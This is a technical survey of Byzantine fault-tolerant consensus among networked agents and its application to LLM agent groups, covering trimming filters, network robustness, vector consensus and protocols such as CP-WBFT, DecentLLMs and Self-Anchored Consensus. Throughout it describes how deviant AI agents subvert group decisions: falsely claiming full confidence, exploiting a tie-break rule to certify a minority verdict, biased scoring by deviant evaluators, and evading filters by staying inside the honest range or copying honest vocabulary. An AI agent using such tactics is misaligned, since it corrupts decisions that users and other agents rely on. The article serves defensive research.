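No network of *n* agents is more than ⌈*n*/2⌉-robust, and the complete network reaches this maximum. A complete network of ten agents is 5-robust and also (5, 5)-robust, so it tolerates four deviants if each sends the same value to everyone. If deviants can send different values to different agents, it tolerates three.

A small group needs nearly every possible link to tolerate as many deviants as possible. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that when *n* is odd, only the complete network is (⌈*n*/2⌉, ⌈*n*/2⌉)-robust. Nine agents that must withstand four non-equivocating deviants therefore need all 36 links.

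Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, worked out the fewest links that give a group of any size its maximum robustness, and showed how to build networks with only that many. Their results leave little room for omitting links. For nine agents to be 5-robust, which allows two deviants in each neighbourhood, six must all be linked to one another and the other three need at least five links each. The network therefore needs at least 27 of the 36 possible links.

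It is also hard to check whether an existing network is robust enough. A single failing pair of sets is enough to prove that a network is not *r*-robust, but proving that it is may require examining every pair. Ten agents give 28,501 pairs, and 30 agents give about 100 trillion. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete for every *r* of 2 or more, so no method is likely to solve it quickly for all large networks. By contrast, efficient algorithms exist for checking connectivity. According to Lee and Panagou, the faster methods for checking robustness either give approximations without guarantees or work only for certain kinds of network.

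Zhang and colleagues found that the problem largely disappears in large random networks, where each possible link exists independently with the same probability. As such a network grows, *r*-robustness appears at the same density of links as *r*-connectivity. For 1,000 agents and *r* = 3, their formula gives an average of about 11 neighbours per agent, although the result is exact only in the limit of very large networks. An organised collective is unlikely to resemble a random network. A collective divided into teams, each with one liaison to the others, is closer to the two groups of five.

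Sparse networks can also be slow. Vaidya and colleagues proved that after *l* rounds, the gap between honest agents is at most 1 − *α*^*l*/2 times its earlier size, where *α* is the smallest weight in any agent's average and *l* is the number of rounds it takes for one part of the honest group to influence all the rest. If each agent averages four values with equal weights and *l* is 3, the guaranteed reduction is less than 1 per cent every three rounds. Agents may converge much faster in practice, but a designer who needs a firm deadline can rely only on the bound.

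### Building robust networks

Since checking is so hard, a designer can instead build a network that is guaranteed to be robust. Zhang and colleagues explain that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust when a new agent joins with links to at least *r* existing members. This holds because, of any two sets of agents in the enlarged network, at least one must be *r*-reachable. If the newcomer is the only member of one set, that set is *r*-reachable because the newcomer has at least *r* neighbours, all outside the set. Otherwise, removing the newcomer from whichever set contains it, if either does, leaves two sets of existing agents, at least one of which was already *r*-reachable in the old network. Putting the newcomer back does not take away any agent's neighbours outside its set.

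To tolerate up to one deviant per neighbourhood, the designer can start with a complete network of five agents, which is 3-robust, and link each new agent to any three existing ones. A hundred agents then need 10 + 95 × 3 = 295 links, compared with 4,950 on a complete network. LeBlanc and colleagues proved a similar rule for (*r*, *s*)-robustness, in which each new agent needs *r* + *s* − 1 links.

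The rule does not specify which existing agents a newcomer should choose. If newcomers prefer agents that already have many links, the network develops a few hubs. It is still robust in the formal sense, but Pirani and colleagues distinguish between faults and attacks. In a network of *n* agents, a single random fault hits a given hub with probability 1/*n*, whereas an attacker can target the hub deliberately.

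Vaidya and colleagues' "core network" is built around 2*f* + 1 hubs, which are linked to one another and to every other agent. The other agents need no links among themselves. This design satisfies the partition condition, so the network tolerates *f* equivocating deviants, even if they are hubs. With *f* = 1 and 100 agents, the network has three hubs and 294 links.

### Relaying messages

Agents can also get more information through their existing links. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022), agents relay one another's values over up to *l* links, or hops, and attach to each value the path it took. A deviant can then falsify the values it relays as well as its own, so *f* deviants can produce many more than *f* false values, and discarding only the *f* highest and *f* lowest values is no longer safe.

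Yuan and Ishii's filter counts the agents that could be responsible for extreme values, rather than the values themselves. An agent sorts everything it has received and works inwards from each end of the list, discarding values for as long as some group of *f* agents could have originated or relayed all of them.

With two hops, this is enough to let the original two groups of five move without the extra link. A1 receives a 1 directly from B1, which also relays the 1s from B2, B3, B4 and B5. A1 receives those four relayed values again through A2, A3, A4 and A5. No single agent lies on all these paths, so with *f* = 1, A1 has to keep some of the 1s, and its value moves toward 1. A1 now handles 25 values per round (five direct and 20 relayed) instead of five.

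Yuan and Ishii generalised robustness to *l* hops and proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the case where deviants send the same messages to all their neighbours. Unlike plain W-MSR, their method requires each agent to know the layout of the network up to *l* hops away, and it also adds traffic. Agents must still be able to tell which neighbour passed them a message, since otherwise a deviant could disguise the path it took.

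Designers can also manage with fewer links by adding a few agents they can assume to be trustworthy, or by counting links that exist only some of the time. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the network does not have to be robust in every round, as long as the gaps between robust rounds stay below some fixed length. In a simulation with 14 agents, one of them deviant, they removed about half of the one-way links in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest agents still converged, but more slowly.

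### Hubs and shared memory in AI collectives

AI agents may communicate through a coordinator or a shared memory. If the coordinator is each agent's only neighbour, trimming does not work. With *f* = 1, each agent discards the coordinator's value whenever it differs from the agent's own, so the agents never change their values, even if the coordinator is honest. With *f* = 0, the agents use the coordinator's value, so a corrupted coordinator can move them to any value.

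Agents can withstand a corrupted hub if they also have enough links to one another. In another run of their simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues made the hub, the agent with the most neighbours, deviant. The honest agents started with values between 0 and 1. Under plain averaging, the hub pulled them outside that range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR they converged inside the range, but the hub could still bring them to any value in it by announcing that value in every round.

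A corrupted hub also reduces how many other deviants the network can tolerate. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the ring also read a shared memory that stores one number, such as the group's current estimate. The memory counts as a neighbour of every agent. If someone corrupts it, every honest agent already has one deviant neighbour, which is all that *f* = 1 allows. The ring could tolerate 200 deviant agents before, but now even one puts the honest agents that hear from it over the limit. To allow one deviant agent per neighbourhood as well as a corrupted memory, the designer has to set *f* = 2. This calls for a 5-robust network, in which each agent listens to nine predecessors instead of five.

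The damage can be greater if the memory also carries the agents' messages to one another. When it works properly, the memory makes the network effectively complete and prevents equivocation, so the group can tolerate deviants as long as they make up less than half of it. But an attacker who can rewrite the memory's entries can falsify every agent's messages by corrupting that one component, and a filter with a small *f* can't remove nearly that many. Signatures would let readers detect altered entries, but the memory could still omit entries.

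A possible remedy, based on the core network, is to give the agents 2*f* + 1 memories instead of one and have them trim what they read. For *f* = 1 this means three memories, kept separate enough that one intruder or software bug cannot corrupt two of them.

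## The case that the theorems carry over when code does the filtering

A language model may not apply the trimming rule as exactly as the theorems require. One response is to have the ordinary program around the model apply it instead. The program can sort the numbers it receives, discard up to *f* from each end and show the model only the rest. Because the program does the filtering, no message can persuade the model to skip it.

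The main evidence for this design comes from two experiments from 2026. In one, language models often failed to agree on a number by themselves, and in the other, a filter written in code largely fixed this problem.

### How often models agree unaided

Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of four, eight or sixteen agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents ran Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-14B, both open models from Alibaba. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round it read a summary of the previous round, proposed a number, gave a short public reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen, so any honest agent's starting number was an acceptable result.

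If all agents are honest, a simple program reaches valid consensus in this game every time. After the first exchange, every agent has the same list of proposals, so a rule such as "adopt the lowest number" makes them agree immediately. The language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a deviant.

The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four agents to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Groups running the larger model succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when the prompt did not mention deviants, but in 59.1 per cent when it warned that there might be some. They also needed about twice as many rounds with the warning. Warning agents about deviants may therefore make a group less able to decide, even when it contains no deviants.

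Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four deviants to eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one deviant sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus, and in some settings every run timed out. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, so the deviants mainly damaged liveness. The stopping rule partly explains this damage. If the deviants never vote to stop, a game with one deviant can still end with votes from six of the eight honest agents, but a game with three or four deviants needs all eight to vote to stop in the same round. Code could also decide when to stop, as in Dolev and colleagues' method, where each member calculates in advance how many rounds it needs.

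More capable models agree more readily. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups of agents choose between two options, neither better than the other. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and then chose again. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

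De Marzo and colleagues described most of the models with a single number, the majority force *β*. If *m* is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, an agent chooses the first option with probability ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. A group of *N* agents becomes unanimous quickly only if *β* exceeds roughly (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models *β* also falls as the group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

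Agreement is harder when agents have conflicting interests. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Half earned more if the group chose red and half if it chose blue, but no agent earned anything unless all of them agreed. In the six settings that all the models played, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models together reached it in 2 of 1,080.

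Whether GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached consensus still depended on the network. When they formed nine tightly connected groups of four, with a single link from each group to the next, they never reached consensus without messages, and they reached it in only 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours stays with its own group, much as trimming agents do in the two groups of five described earlier.

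Some language models can therefore now reach agreement, but the argument for code does not depend on models failing to agree. The experiments with the more capable models included no deviants, and a success rate applies only to the conditions tested. The theorems cover everything that *f* deviants could do, provided the honest agents follow the rule.

### What happened when code filtered the numbers

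Anand and Pappas tested the filter with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but they exchanged numbers without reasons and saw only the previous round. Anand and Pappas prompted the honest agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. The deviants ran the same model but were instructed to split the group by pushing some honest agents up and others down.

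With 15 honest agents, the condition *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 allows up to seven deviants. Without the filter, agreement failed well below that number. At the standard setting for randomness in the model's output, the honest agents agreed in seven of ten trials with no deviant, one of ten with two deviants and three of ten with four. At a higher setting, they agreed nine times with no deviant and never with two or four. With six deviants they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Anand and Pappas point out that this does not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that some rule succeeds.

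When code removed the extremes and *f* matched the true number of deviants, the honest agents agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials at each setting. They also agreed in every trial of the test described earlier, in which *f* was too high.

The filter kept working even with more than seven deviants. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the limit means only that some strategy could defeat the agents, and that these deviants sent extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A second reason is that each deviant sent the same number to everyone, and LeBlanc and colleagues' theorem allows up to 14 such deviants alongside 15 honest agents on a complete network.

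The filter also made the model's task much easier. On a complete network, it leaves all the agents with nearly the same numbers. With no deviants and *f* = 6, only about three of the 15 proposals remain, all from the middle of the list, so the honest agents answer almost identical prompts about a few numbers close together.

The filter made little difference on a densely linked but incomplete network. Anand and Pappas checked every relevant division of this network and confirmed that it met Vaidya and colleagues' condition for up to four deviants. With four or fewer deviants, the agents usually agreed even without the filter. Anand and Pappas suggest that filtering adds less when the network is already robust. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter helped most on a complete network, which is the most robust kind.

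These results are encouraging but narrow. Nobody told the deviants about the filter, and Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. They tested only one small model, and many of their figures come from just ten trials. By their error-bar method, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent.

### How much the code must take over

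The theorems did not yet fully apply in this experiment, because code filtered the numbers but the model still generated the next one. The convergence proofs require the last step of the rule to be a weighted average, but a model can return any number.

Code could partly correct this by replacing any answer outside the range of the surviving numbers with the nearest number inside it. If there are at most *f* deviants, the surviving numbers all lie in the honest range, so this ensures validity. It doesn't ensure agreement, because a model might repeat its old number forever. For the full guarantee, code must also calculate the average, so the model contributes only its starting value.

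However, as code takes over more of the process, the agents can learn less from one another. Gao's groups did far better when they exchanged explanations as well as numbers than when they exchanged only numbers.

A designer could let the agents talk first, then have each commit to a number and let code run the protocol on those numbers. The guarantee would cover only the second stage, so a deviant could still use the discussion to persuade honest agents to start from bad numbers, which the protocol would treat as honest values. Anand and Pappas's agents had no such discussion, so their results do not show how well a numerical filter works when persuasive text accompanies the numbers.

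### Plans with several numbers

AI agents usually have to agree on plans, answers and texts, and Anand and Pappas name such tasks as the next step for research. Some plans can easily be written as a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d* dimensions. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) represents an agent's proposal or assessment this way and applies the model to language-model agents planning a piece of software. However, its agents all cooperate and use plain averaging, which lets a single stubborn deviant move the group's result to any value.

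As the earlier example with three extra workers showed, trimming each number separately can produce a plan that nobody wants. Taking the median of each number can do the same even when no agent is deviant. Suppose three honest agents must divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to give all of it to a different one. Their proposals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For every project, two agents propose 0 and one proposes 1, so the median is 0 and the combined plan, (0, 0, 0), funds nothing. Any weighted average of the three proposals would spend the whole budget, so (0, 0, 0) lies outside their convex hull.

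Requiring the result to lie inside the honest hull prevents this. Vaidya and Garg (2013) point out in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* that the group's plan is then feasible if every honest proposal is feasible and any mixture of feasible plans is also feasible.

Mendes and Herlihy introduced this stricter problem, called Byzantine vector consensus, at about the same time as Vaidya and Garg. The honest agents must all choose the same point, and it must lie in the convex hull of their starting points. Vaidya and Garg proved that with synchronous rounds and a complete network, this is possible if and only if

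*n* ≥ max(3*f* + 1, (*d* + 1)*f* + 1).

The first term is the familiar limit for a single number. The second grows with the number of dimensions and exceeds the first when there are more than two.

| Numbers to agree on (*d*) | Agents needed for *f* = 1 | Agents needed for *f* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 12 | 34 |
| 768 | 770 | 2,308 |

The budget example also shows why four agents are too few for three dimensions. Add a fourth agent that proposes (0, 0, 0), and suppose everyone can see all four proposals. Any one of the agents might be the deviant, so the result must lie in the hull of every set of three proposals. If the first agent is the deviant, the other three all give the first project 0, so the result must too. The same reasoning applies to the second and third projects, which leaves only (0, 0, 0). But if the fourth agent is the deviant, the result must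 spend the whole budget, so no point meets all four conditions. Signatures or a shared transcript would not help, because the agents already see the same proposals and still cannot tell which one to leave out.

Vaidya and Garg give a method that works when there are enough agents. The agents first share their proposals through a protocol for exact agreement, so that all honest agents hold the same list. For every way of leaving out *f* proposals, they compute the convex hull of the rest. They then use a fixed rule to pick a point that lies in all these hulls. At least one hull is formed from only honest proposals, so the point is valid. When each proposal is a single number, this amounts to trimming, because the hulls overlap in the interval left after discarding the *f* lowest and *f* highest values.

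Such a point always exists because of a theorem by Helge Tverberg. Any (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 points in *d* dimensions can form *f* + 1 separate groups whose convex hulls share a point. Leaving out *f* proposals takes points from at most *f* of these groups, so at least one group stays whole. The shared point therefore still lies in the convex hull of the remaining proposals.

Twelve agents can thus agree on a plan with ten numbers despite one deviant. Ten agents can agree on at most eight numbers with one deviant, and at most two with three deviants. If messages have no delivery deadline, the requirement rises to (*d* + 2)*f* + 1 agents, even for approximate agreement. Simple methods in which agents repeatedly exchange and update their current points, as in trimming, need that many even when rounds are synchronous.

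The calculations can also become heavy. With 34 agents, three of them deviant, and ten numbers in each proposal, there are 5,984 ways to leave out three proposals, each with its own hull. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that needs less computation, for networks in which agents hear only from neighbours. An agent sorts its neighbours' points by one coordinate, changing the coordinate each round. It computes one safe point from the (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 lowest points and another from the (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 highest, then averages both with its own point. The computation no longer grows with the number of neighbours, but every agent needs at least (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 of them.

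The network conditions for agreeing on vectors are also less settled than those for agreeing on single numbers. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) proves a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, but the two differ when the vectors have more than one dimension.

### Asking for less than the convex hull

A designer can avoid the dimension bound by weakening validity so that each number only has to lie within the range of the honest agents' values for that number. Then 3*f* + 1 agents suffice in any number of dimensions. This weaker condition may be enough when the numbers are unrelated, such as separate estimates of two prices, but it is not enough when they must fit together, as the unfunded projects show.

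Intermediate requirements reduce the number of agents needed by surprisingly little. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (Xiang and Vaidya, 2016) considers a rule under which the result must lie in the honest hull for every pair of coordinates, but not necessarily for all coordinates together. The full bound still applies under this rule. It also applies if the result may lie a fixed distance outside the hull, because the proposals that cause the problem can be scaled up until that distance is negligible. A tolerance that grows with the disagreement among honest agents does help. With one deviant and at least three dimensions, *d* + 1 agents are enough, instead of *d* + 2, if the result may miss the hull by half the distance between the two closest honest proposals.

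Under a looser condition, the number of agents needed does not depend on dimension. The result need only lie within √6 (about 2.45) radii of the centre of the smallest ball that contains all honest proposals. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) shows that 3*f* + 1 agents can then reach approximate agreement in any number of dimensions. A group of four could therefore tolerate one deviant even if each proposal consisted of 768 numbers. The radius of the smallest ball around the honest agents' current points falls by at least 13 per cent per round, so 33 rounds reduce it more than a hundredfold.

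In the budget example, however, this condition excludes very little. The ball's centre gives each project a third of the budget, and its radius is about 0.82. The plan (0, 0, 0) is only 0.58 from the centre, so it lies inside the ball even without the extra allowance. With the allowance, the condition would permit a plan that spends more than four times the budget. A ball around the honest proposals makes sense when small errors in any direction are equally harmless, but it can include plans that violate the constraints that make a plan workable.

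Code can check some constraints directly. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) gives a protocol for agents that can test whether a proposal is acceptable. The protocol tolerates deviants as long as they make up less than a third of the group, regardless of the number of dimensions and even when messages have no delivery deadline. For a budget, the test might be that the shares add up to 1, which would rule out a plan that funds nothing but not a balanced plan that serves only the deviant.

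### Texts as points in space

Designers can also use an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, often 768 of them, so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Exact vector consensus on lists of that length would require 770 agents to guard against one deviant. A point inside the honest hull also might not correspond to any actual text.

The honest texts may also be too far apart for a filter to work. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) had groups of ten agents, two of them deviant, judge climate claims and explain their verdicts. Some deviants gave the same verdict as most of the honest agents and cited real evidence, but supported the verdict with faulty reasoning. In a preliminary test on ten claims, Xu and Ounis measured the angle between each text and the centre of the honest ones. The typical honest text was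 30 degrees away, but one in ten was more than 57 degrees away. The typical faulty text was between 33 and 49 degrees away, depending on the type of attack. Any limit wide enough to keep nine tenths of the honest texts would therefore also let most of the faulty ones through.

When Xu and Ounis imposed a tighter format on the agents' answers, the honest answers moved about twenty times closer together while the faulty ones stayed as far away as before, so a filter could in principle separate them. A designer who wants to filter by code may therefore gain more from restricting what agents can write than from choosing a better measure of distance.

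A cruder measure also worked better on free text. Xu and Ounis compared each explanation with the words that most of the other agents had used. With the limit set to reject 5 per cent of honest explanations, word overlap caught between 38 and 80 per cent of the faulty ones, while the embedding model caught at most 8 per cent. Ordinary code can count words, and every agent will get exactly the same result. But the deviants did not know about this filter, and a deviant that copied the honest agents' vocabulary could probably defeat it. Word overlap also cannot detect a mistake that most of the agents share.

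### Voting on a short list

The simplest reply is to avoid geometry and let the agents vote on a few options. The number of details in each option then doesn't matter, because each agent names only one option. Each option must be a complete plan, however, because if the three agents in the budget example voted on each project separately, every project would lose two to one.

Xu and Ounis found that, on their task, a majority vote on the verdict alone reached a decision on exactly the same claims as their more elaborate protocol, which also compared the explanations. They explained this with a proof that whenever enough similar explanations support a verdict to guarantee that it is valid, that verdict already leads the vote by more than *f*.

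Voting guarantees a weaker form of validity than trimming does. The usual requirement, called strong validity, is that if all honest agents propose the same option, the group must choose it. If the honest agents disagree, strong validity does not constrain the result. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that strong validity requires deviants to be a minority, even with signatures. Suppose half the agents propose option 0, half propose option 1, and either half might be entirely deviant. The group must choose 0 if the first half is honest and 1 if the second half is, but no honest agent can tell which is the case.

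Deviants can exploit such disagreement. While checking their own protocol, Xu and Ounis found a case in which eight honest agents split five to three between the verdicts "insufficient evidence" and "support". Two deviants voted for "support", which produced a five-five tie, and the published tie-breaking rule selected "support". The group therefore issued a fully certified decision for the honest minority's view. Xu and Ounis changed the protocol so that the winning option must lead by at least one vote.

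A lead of one vote still does not prove that most honest agents prefer the winner, since the deviants may have supplied it. The lead must exceed *f* votes to ensure that the winner would stay ahead without the deviants' votes. Requiring this lead weakens liveness, because the group may fail to reach a decision. With two options, eight honest agents and two deviants, the rule guarantees a decision only if the honest agents split at least seven to one. Otherwise the deviants can back the losing side and shrink the lead to two or less. The group then needs another procedure, such as another round of discussion or a default option.

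Models can be good at choosing from a short list. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal. When several robots were competing for the same goal, each used its own copy of a language model to decide which of them should have it, without exchanging further messages. In 8,511 such conflicts, copies of the same model agreed on the first attempt more than 90 per cent of the time for five of the seven models tested. The rates ranged from 60.6 to 99.0 per cent. If two attempts failed, the program picked a winner at random, which guaranteed a decision.

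Sinishaw and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number. This rule can never produce disagreement, but teams using it took 0.28 to 2.76 more steps on average, depending on the model, than when the model chose. The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps on average. Code that decides everything can thus guarantee agreement but lead to worse assignments, while the models can still use their judgement if the code only counts votes and breaks deadlocks. None of these robots was deviant, and all the robots in a team ran copies of the same model, so the experiment does not show how well such a vote would work under attack.

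A vote also protects only the choice among the listed options. A deviant that helps write the list can leave out the best plan or add an attractive bad one. The right answer may be missing even when every agent is honest, as in Gao's staffing task, where no agent's opening proposal was high enough.

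## The case for judging what agents say

A trimming filter discards an estimate of 20 workers if it is the highest, regardless of the reason given for it. The processors of 1982 could do little with a number except compare it with others. A language model can also read the reason. It can redo a calculation, detect that another agent has counted the same contract twice, or see that an answer does not address the question. People who hold the second view want agents to use this ability, and hope that a group could then reach the right answer even if most of its members are deviant.

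In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for judging what agents say. They criticise classical protocols for ignoring how confident an agent is and what its messages mean, and they report that language-model agents show "stronger skepticism" towards wrong messages than traditional agents do. In a first experiment, they connected seven agents in several kinds of network and made six of them "Byzantine". When every agent was connected to every other, the agents' average accuracy on ten school-level maths problems rose from 62.9 to 81.4 per cent after they exchanged answers, and the group got nine of the ten problems right. Groups of simulated traditional agents failed once more than two or three of the seven were deviant.

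The six deviant agents were mild. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and did their best to solve the problems, while the one honest agent ran the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Even if the honest agent was right every time, the deviants must have been right about 57 per cent of the time to produce the starting average of 62.9 per cent.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng and colleagues then designed CP-WBFT, a three-step protocol that gives more influence to agents that are more likely to be right.

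1. Each agent answers the question, and a probe assigns the answer a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one that has a higher confidence than its own.
3. For each answer, the protocol averages the confidence of the agents that now support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one example, the right answer to a maths problem is 6. One agent answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each. A majority vote would choose 18, but CP-WBFT chooses 6 because that answer has the higher average confidence.

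There are two kinds of probe, and the prompt-level probe has the agent state its confidence. The hidden-level probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. It averages them over the whole answer, compresses the resulting 4,096 numbers to 256, and feeds these to a small classifier that estimates whether the answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers labelled right or wrong. On maths problems, the classifier was right about 85 per cent of the time.

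They tested both probes with six deviants among seven agents, a fault rate of 85.7 per cent. With the hidden-level probe and a complete network, average accuracy rose from 14.3 to 100 per cent on both maths and a safety task that tests whether models recognise which questions they should answer. The extended version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), reports the same final accuracy with 14 deviants among 15 agents. Final accuracy was lower in sparser networks. In a chain of seven, only 42.9 per cent of the agents ended with the right answer, although the protocol still selected the right answer every time.

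The prompt-level probe was weaker. On a complete network it raised accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent in maths but only from 25.7 to 30 per cent on the safety task. In a star-shaped network with a deviant at the centre, accuracy on the safety task fell from 17.1 to 4.3 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about deviants that lie. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen to separate a strong model from a weak one. The starting accuracy of 14.3 per cent is one in seven, as expected if the honest agent was always right and the other six always wrong. The six were again a weaker model that followed instructions, and they were told in the prompt-level probe to "honestly assess" their confidence. The experiment shows that a group can find its most competent member when everyone reports sincerely, but a deviant could claim to be certain. The hidden-level probe does not rely on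 the agent's own report, but someone other than the agent has to run it and needs access to the internals of every member's model.

### Scoring by separate evaluators

Agents can also judge one another's answers. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls. A leader agent proposes its answer, and the other agents vote for it unless they judge their own to be better. Agents that have given good answers and behaved reliably have more voting weight, and the proposal needs more than two thirds of the total weight. The proofs still assume *n* = 3*f* + 1, so the weighting does not increase the number of deviants they allow.

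Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out two weaknesses of such leader-based systems. The group may accept a mediocre answer because agents with worse answers vote for it, and when several deviant leaders come up in a row, each one forces a new round. Their alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader and divides the agents into workers and evaluators.

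1. The workers answer the question separately. Each sends its answer to all evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents it from sending them different versions.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. They cover contradicted facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

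DecentLLMs combines the scores using the geometric median. If evaluator *k* gives an answer the list of scores Aₖ, the geometric median is the point *z* that minimises Σ ‖*z* − Aₖ‖, the sum of its distances to all the lists. When each list has only one score, this is the ordinary median, which stays between the lowest and highest honest scores as long as most evaluators are honest. In an example from Jo and Park, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer totals between 66 and 100, and one deviant gave it 0. The average of these totals is 78.9, but the score from the geometric median was 88.2.

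DecentLLMs therefore protects the evaluators' scores much as trimming protects agents' numbers. It assumes an honest majority among both the evaluators and the workers, although the selection step doesn't favor an answer because many workers share it.

DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules by assuming that each would accept an answer from a particular place in the ranking, rather than by running the rules in full. The evaluators included models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far more capable than the small open models that served as workers. Part of the success may therefore come from the evaluators' own knowledge, and a user might have done as well by asking them directly.

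Jo and Park also added deviant evaluators to the eight honest ones in their example. The deviant evaluators gave full marks to a deviant worker's answer and zero to the rest. The group still chose a correct answer with six deviant evaluators, but with seven it chose the deviant worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The geometric median limits how far deviants can move a score, but a shift within that limit may still change the ranking, especially if honest evaluators disagree.

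The evaluators disagreed and were sometimes wrong. In the example with one deviant evaluator, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, ahead of two correct answers at 80.4 and 55.6. Jo and Park conclude that the evaluators' scoring needs to become more reliable.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score the answers it receives, so a sender can no longer gain influence by claiming to be certain. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, adapts W-MSR to text.

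1. Each agent writes an answer and scores it between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives from them. For this, the model first solves the problem itself and then compares.
3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards the *f* lowest. If there are *f* or fewer, it discards them all.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores, along with its own current answer, and asks for a revised one. The prompt tells the model to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes it is correct.

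The agents score their revised answers and repeat the last three steps for a fixed number of rounds. For example, if *f* = 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, it discards the three lowest and keeps the 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If it had scored its own answer 0.2, it would have discarded only the 0.1. An agent that gives its own answer a low score therefore keeps more of its neighbours' answers.

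Unlike W-MSR, this filter discards only the lowest-scoring answers, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer. Ordinary code discards them, so the model never sees them when it revises. But the model writes the next answer, so the proofs that W-MSR converges do not apply. The method also needs 91 model calls per question when seven agents talk for six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

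### When a deviant claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT using deviants that always report a confidence of 1.0. Most groups had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one adversary. Lee and colleagues set *f* to 3 because they count both the adversary and the two weak agents as faulty.

On 100 competition problems sampled from the MATH dataset, CP-WBFT lowered the seven agents' average accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the network, while Self-Anchored Consensus raised it by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Under CP-WBFT the weak agents improved, but the strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 41 and 50 per cent. This happened because, in step 2 of CP-WBFT, any honest agent that admits some doubt adopts the answer of a neighbour that claims to have none.

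The pattern was similar on other problems. The table shows the change in average accuracy in percentage points, with ranges spanning different networks. The last row is for groups of four strong agents and three adversaries.

| Problems | Strong agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 sampled | GPT-4o-mini | −17.5 to −8.7 | +0.4 to +3.0 |
| MATH-500, all 500 | Qwen3-4B | −11.1 to −2.8 | +5.4 to +6.5 |
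| Common sense, 30 sampled | GPT-5 | −54.7 to −32.4 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −61.9 to −39.5 | −2.8 to −1.0 |
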